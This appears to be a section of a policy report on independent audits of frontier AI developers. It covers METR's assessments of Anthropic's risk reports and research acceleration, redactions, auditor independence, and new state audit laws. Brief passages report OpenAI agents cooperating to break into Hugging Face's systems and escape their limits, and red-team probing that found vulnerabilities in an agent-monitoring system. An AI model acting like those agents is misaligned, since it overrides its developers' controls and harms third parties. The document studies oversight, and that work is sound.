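METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. The reviewers tried to mark where this evidence had influenced them, but they did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to keep it out of the public report.

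### A review of the argument about misalignment

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (August 2026) ran to 186 pages. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company bases its case on numbered claims, which appear in the report's contents list. These include claims that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

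This structure lets an auditor test the evidence for each claim and then check whether the conclusion follows. The hardest claim to check is that Anthropic has thought of the important threats, because a list of threats doesn't show what it omits. An outsider with different assumptions is most useful for checking this claim. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is not an independent opinion on whether Claude can be trusted.

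METR's review of this section was modest. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed any passage from their review or stopped them from publishing it, but it did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, if a company can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones may give too favourable an impression. New York's employers could similarly pay for a bias audit and then keep the results private.

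Anthropic announced different terms in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promised METR "employee-like access" and said METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It expected evaluators, among other things, to have expertise in testing frontier models and to own no shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team received desks and company equipment, but Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

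### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its most ambitious assessment, which tried to determine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build a better successor, the company's capabilities could advance faster than its precautions, and outsiders might learn of it too late.

METR's review of Anthropic was more like a financial audit than a capability test. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not test the unreleased models or ask to, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

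Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. The other estimates in the assessment show how uncertain the figure is:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
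| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The index combines results from many benchmarks. METR's main analysis found that Anthropic progressed nearly twice as fast in the year from October 2025 as it had before. This result depends heavily on the estimate of the earlier pace. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, which is a 1.9-fold speed-up. If the earlier models were better than their scores suggested and the true earlier pace was 13 points a year, the speed-up falls to about 1.5. METR considered a similar explanation for the lower figure of 1.4. Another possibility was that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

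METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. If that is right and the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. But in informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait weeks for the training run.

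Unreleased models made the trend clearer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The internal models' scores made that explanation much less plausible. An outside auditor with black-box access to the public products could not have seen this.

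### Why METR thought the August report understated the pace

Anthropic's framework sets a threshold for this risk. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment and was writing in a personal capacity, summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

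In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

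The public sentence was defensible as Anthropic's best estimate, but it misled readers who wanted to know how close the company was to its own threshold, because it omitted that Anthropic might already have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July. It disagrees about the early warning, which METR thought the company had plausibly already reached.

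People can reasonably disagree about how to apply the threshold. Its baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow in that period, METR's figure is too high to compare with the threshold. Anthropic had also updated the threshold shortly before the report. It may have had good reasons, but a company that is audited against its own framework can change the standard it has to meet.

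Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met it. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. METR's work may have hastened the statement, but METR had published no forecasts of future models, and Anthropic had made its own forecasts.

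### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that its evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators list what they saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts.

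Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as profit, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to a less careful competitor. But it would also justify redacting almost anything interesting, and Anthropic alone decided how to apply it.

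METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions matter more, because readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree. Someone with legal authority could read the full version without publishing it, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

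METR's list of redactions still lets readers know roughly what is missing from its assessment and that the missing material influenced the conclusions. This is a real improvement on New York State's AI inventory, which doesn't show which systems agencies withheld or why.

### Independence from an auditee who controls access

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. These practices are stricter than those New York's hiring law requires of auditors.

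An auditee can withhold access as well as money. In Gujarat, a factory could punish a strict auditor by hiring someone else. Anthropic could do much the same by refusing METR access next time, and METR admits that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Halfway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had reached no conclusion on that question and could report only that the check had not taken place.

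Such a check could be revealing. If a company tells the public that safety comes first, the share of its computers used for safety work is better evidence of this than its principles are. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the check, but the arrangement was voluntary, so it did not need one.

METR still got more access than it had expected, and Anthropic let it publish an unwelcome finding in the weeks after the company filed to go public. Not every developer will agree to such terms. Access is also not enough to guarantee a good audit. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter too. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat most of METR's analysis.

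### An inquiry after an incident

METR reviewed Anthropic under a plan they had both agreed to. In August 2026, METR published an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. An auditor checking a risk report asks whether a company has good grounds for its confidence, while an incident investigator has to explain what went wrong.

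Auditors can use the explanation in later audits. If a company assumes in its risk report that its agents would not cooperate to escape their limits, an inquiry into a case where they did is direct evidence against that assumption. Tests devised in advance cannot replace such inquiries, because people tend to test for failures they have already imagined.

Speed and secrecy limited the OpenAI inquiry more than they limited the work at Anthropic. The researchers spent a combined 18 working days on site at OpenAI, against nearly 140 at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to the questions beforehand. Airlines have no such say over what accident investigators may ask, and a company whose systems have just attacked another company has an even stronger reason than usual to keep the questions narrow.

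Auditors can also look for such weaknesses before an incident. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. A METR employee did a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. Both were system-level audits, in Gomez and colleagues' terms, and they found problems that a company could fix the same week.

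### Illinois requires yearly audits

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the change as a move from self-reporting to verification.

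The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes as companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish a framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity, its internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks from models it uses internally. Covering internal use improves on audits that begin only when a product reaches customers.

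An independent third party must check the company's compliance every year. The law also has rules on the auditor's access, how long the results must be kept and their publication. These are what this report calls commissioned audits, because the developer hires the auditor. Late amendments clarified who is qualified to do the work, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. According to the news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments responded to concerns from several parties, including Anthropic. As in the Netherlands, a company that will be audited had some influence on the audit rules.

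According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), companies must file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The firm thinks the three states' similar laws already amount to a national standard in practice, because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for Illinois.

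The law's weak point is its audit criteria. Legislators have prescribed the topics that a company's framework must cover, but the company writes most of the content. A promise to test models "regularly" is easier to meet than a promise to test them every month, so an auditor who only checks compliance would give the vaguer company the better report. Publishing the frameworks offsets this a little, since readers can compare what different companies promise.

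The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the largest developers earn many times more. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of revenue for most violations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so individuals cannot sue under it.

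The law also covers a narrow range of harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in one version of the bill, includes in "catastrophic risk" a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A chatbot that gives thousands of people wrong information about abortion law would fall outside that definition. The narrow scope is reasonable for a law about disasters, but a clean audit in Illinois will provide no information about a model's everyday errors.

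### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California has done the opposite and started by regulating auditors, with two complementary laws passed in 2026. Senate Bill 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists as law since 9 September, concerns "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that check AI systems and models against state law. Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to the news site CIO Dive.

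According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a state agency will bring together working groups of interested parties under SB 813 to develop standards and procedures for verification organisations. AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or carries out AI audits to register. A registry would at least let the state remove an auditor that used random scores as test data, as some did in New York.

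An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write the standards itself, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and higher ones for developers that wanted to show they substantially exceeded the minimum. Working groups are cheaper than a commission and can draw on more expertise. But developers can afford to send people to every meeting, and a commission would have had its own staff to help it resist their influence.

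If officials read the definition of an audit broadly, a rule against unregistered audits could also hinder academics and journalists who examine systems without the owner's consent. *Gender Shades* would have been a poor fit for a registry designed for firms with clients. A narrow reading that covers only hired auditors would avoid this problem.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. House Bill 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how the state could license verification organisations and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

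| | Illinois | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 315 | SB 813 and AB 1405 | HB 797 |
| Main effect | Large frontier developers must have a yearly independent audit | The state develops standards for verification bodies and registers auditors | A commission studies licensing |
| Who hires the auditor | The developer | Whoever wants an audit | Not yet settled |
| Next step | Audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 | Working groups and registry | Possible bill in early 2027 |

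### Federal proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Illinois law. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, a September 2026 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, covers ideas from Congress, the executive branch and the industry. Some people want independent audits for particular uses of AI, and others want a market of verification bodies that certify models. More centralised proposals would have a single organisation test models, or a government body approve them before release. Another idea is to place outsiders inside the companies, as Anthropic has done with METR.

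Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets each company decide whom to invite and what they may see. It would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping the check on its computing power.

A government body that approves models before release could stop a dangerous launch, which no auditor discussed in this section can do. But it would need experts who can earn far more at AI companies, and it could delay useful products for months. A market of private certifiers would be quicker to set up, but developers could choose a lenient certifier.

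### Should audits be compulsory?

METR's work at Anthropic provides the best argument for compulsory audits. As an outsider, METR compared the private and public versions of a risk report and found that the public one left out something important. Anthropic is unusually open and chose to allow this. The companies that most need such a comparison are the least likely to volunteer for one. A law could also give auditors a right to the evidence, so they could be strict without fear of losing access.

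The shortage of auditors is a serious objection. METR had six people at Anthropic in October, and Gomez and colleagues count safety specialists among the main costs of model-level audits. If several developers need a yearly audit from 2028, they may compete for the same few experts, who could also earn more by working for a developer. An inexperienced firm might then win the contracts and check paperwork. However, the shortage exists partly because these audits have not been compulsory, and New York's hiring law did create work for auditors.

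A lack of agreed standards is harder to overcome. CDT says that researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which stake their reputations on every audit they sign. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example shows that a failure can ruin an auditor, but Andersen's fear for its reputation did not protect Enron's investors, even though the firm had detailed accounting standards to work with.

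Bogen and two colleagues warn in CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that if third-party assessment is done badly, assessors might overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that most affect people. They add that poor rules might even "do more to protect AI companies than people". They cite New York's hiring law as a cautionary example, because its scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

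A weak audit could protect a developer. After an accident, the company could tell a court that an independent expert had found it compliant, much as laboratories have relied on lenient standards for DNA software. It could also tell legislators that further rules were unnecessary, and customers might stop asking their own questions. The risk grows if a law gives certified companies some legal protection, because a certificate is then worth buying even if the audit is poor.

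Audits could still be compulsory, but they should first cover what an auditor can check without an agreed measure of catastrophic risk: whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the results reached the board, and whether the public version of a risk report matches the private one. A small team can do this, and two competent auditors would probably agree on the answers. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder, and an auditor who certified that a model is generally safe would be claiming knowledge that nobody yet has. Illinois could set detailed requirements for the narrower checks before 2028, and California's working groups could write standards for them.
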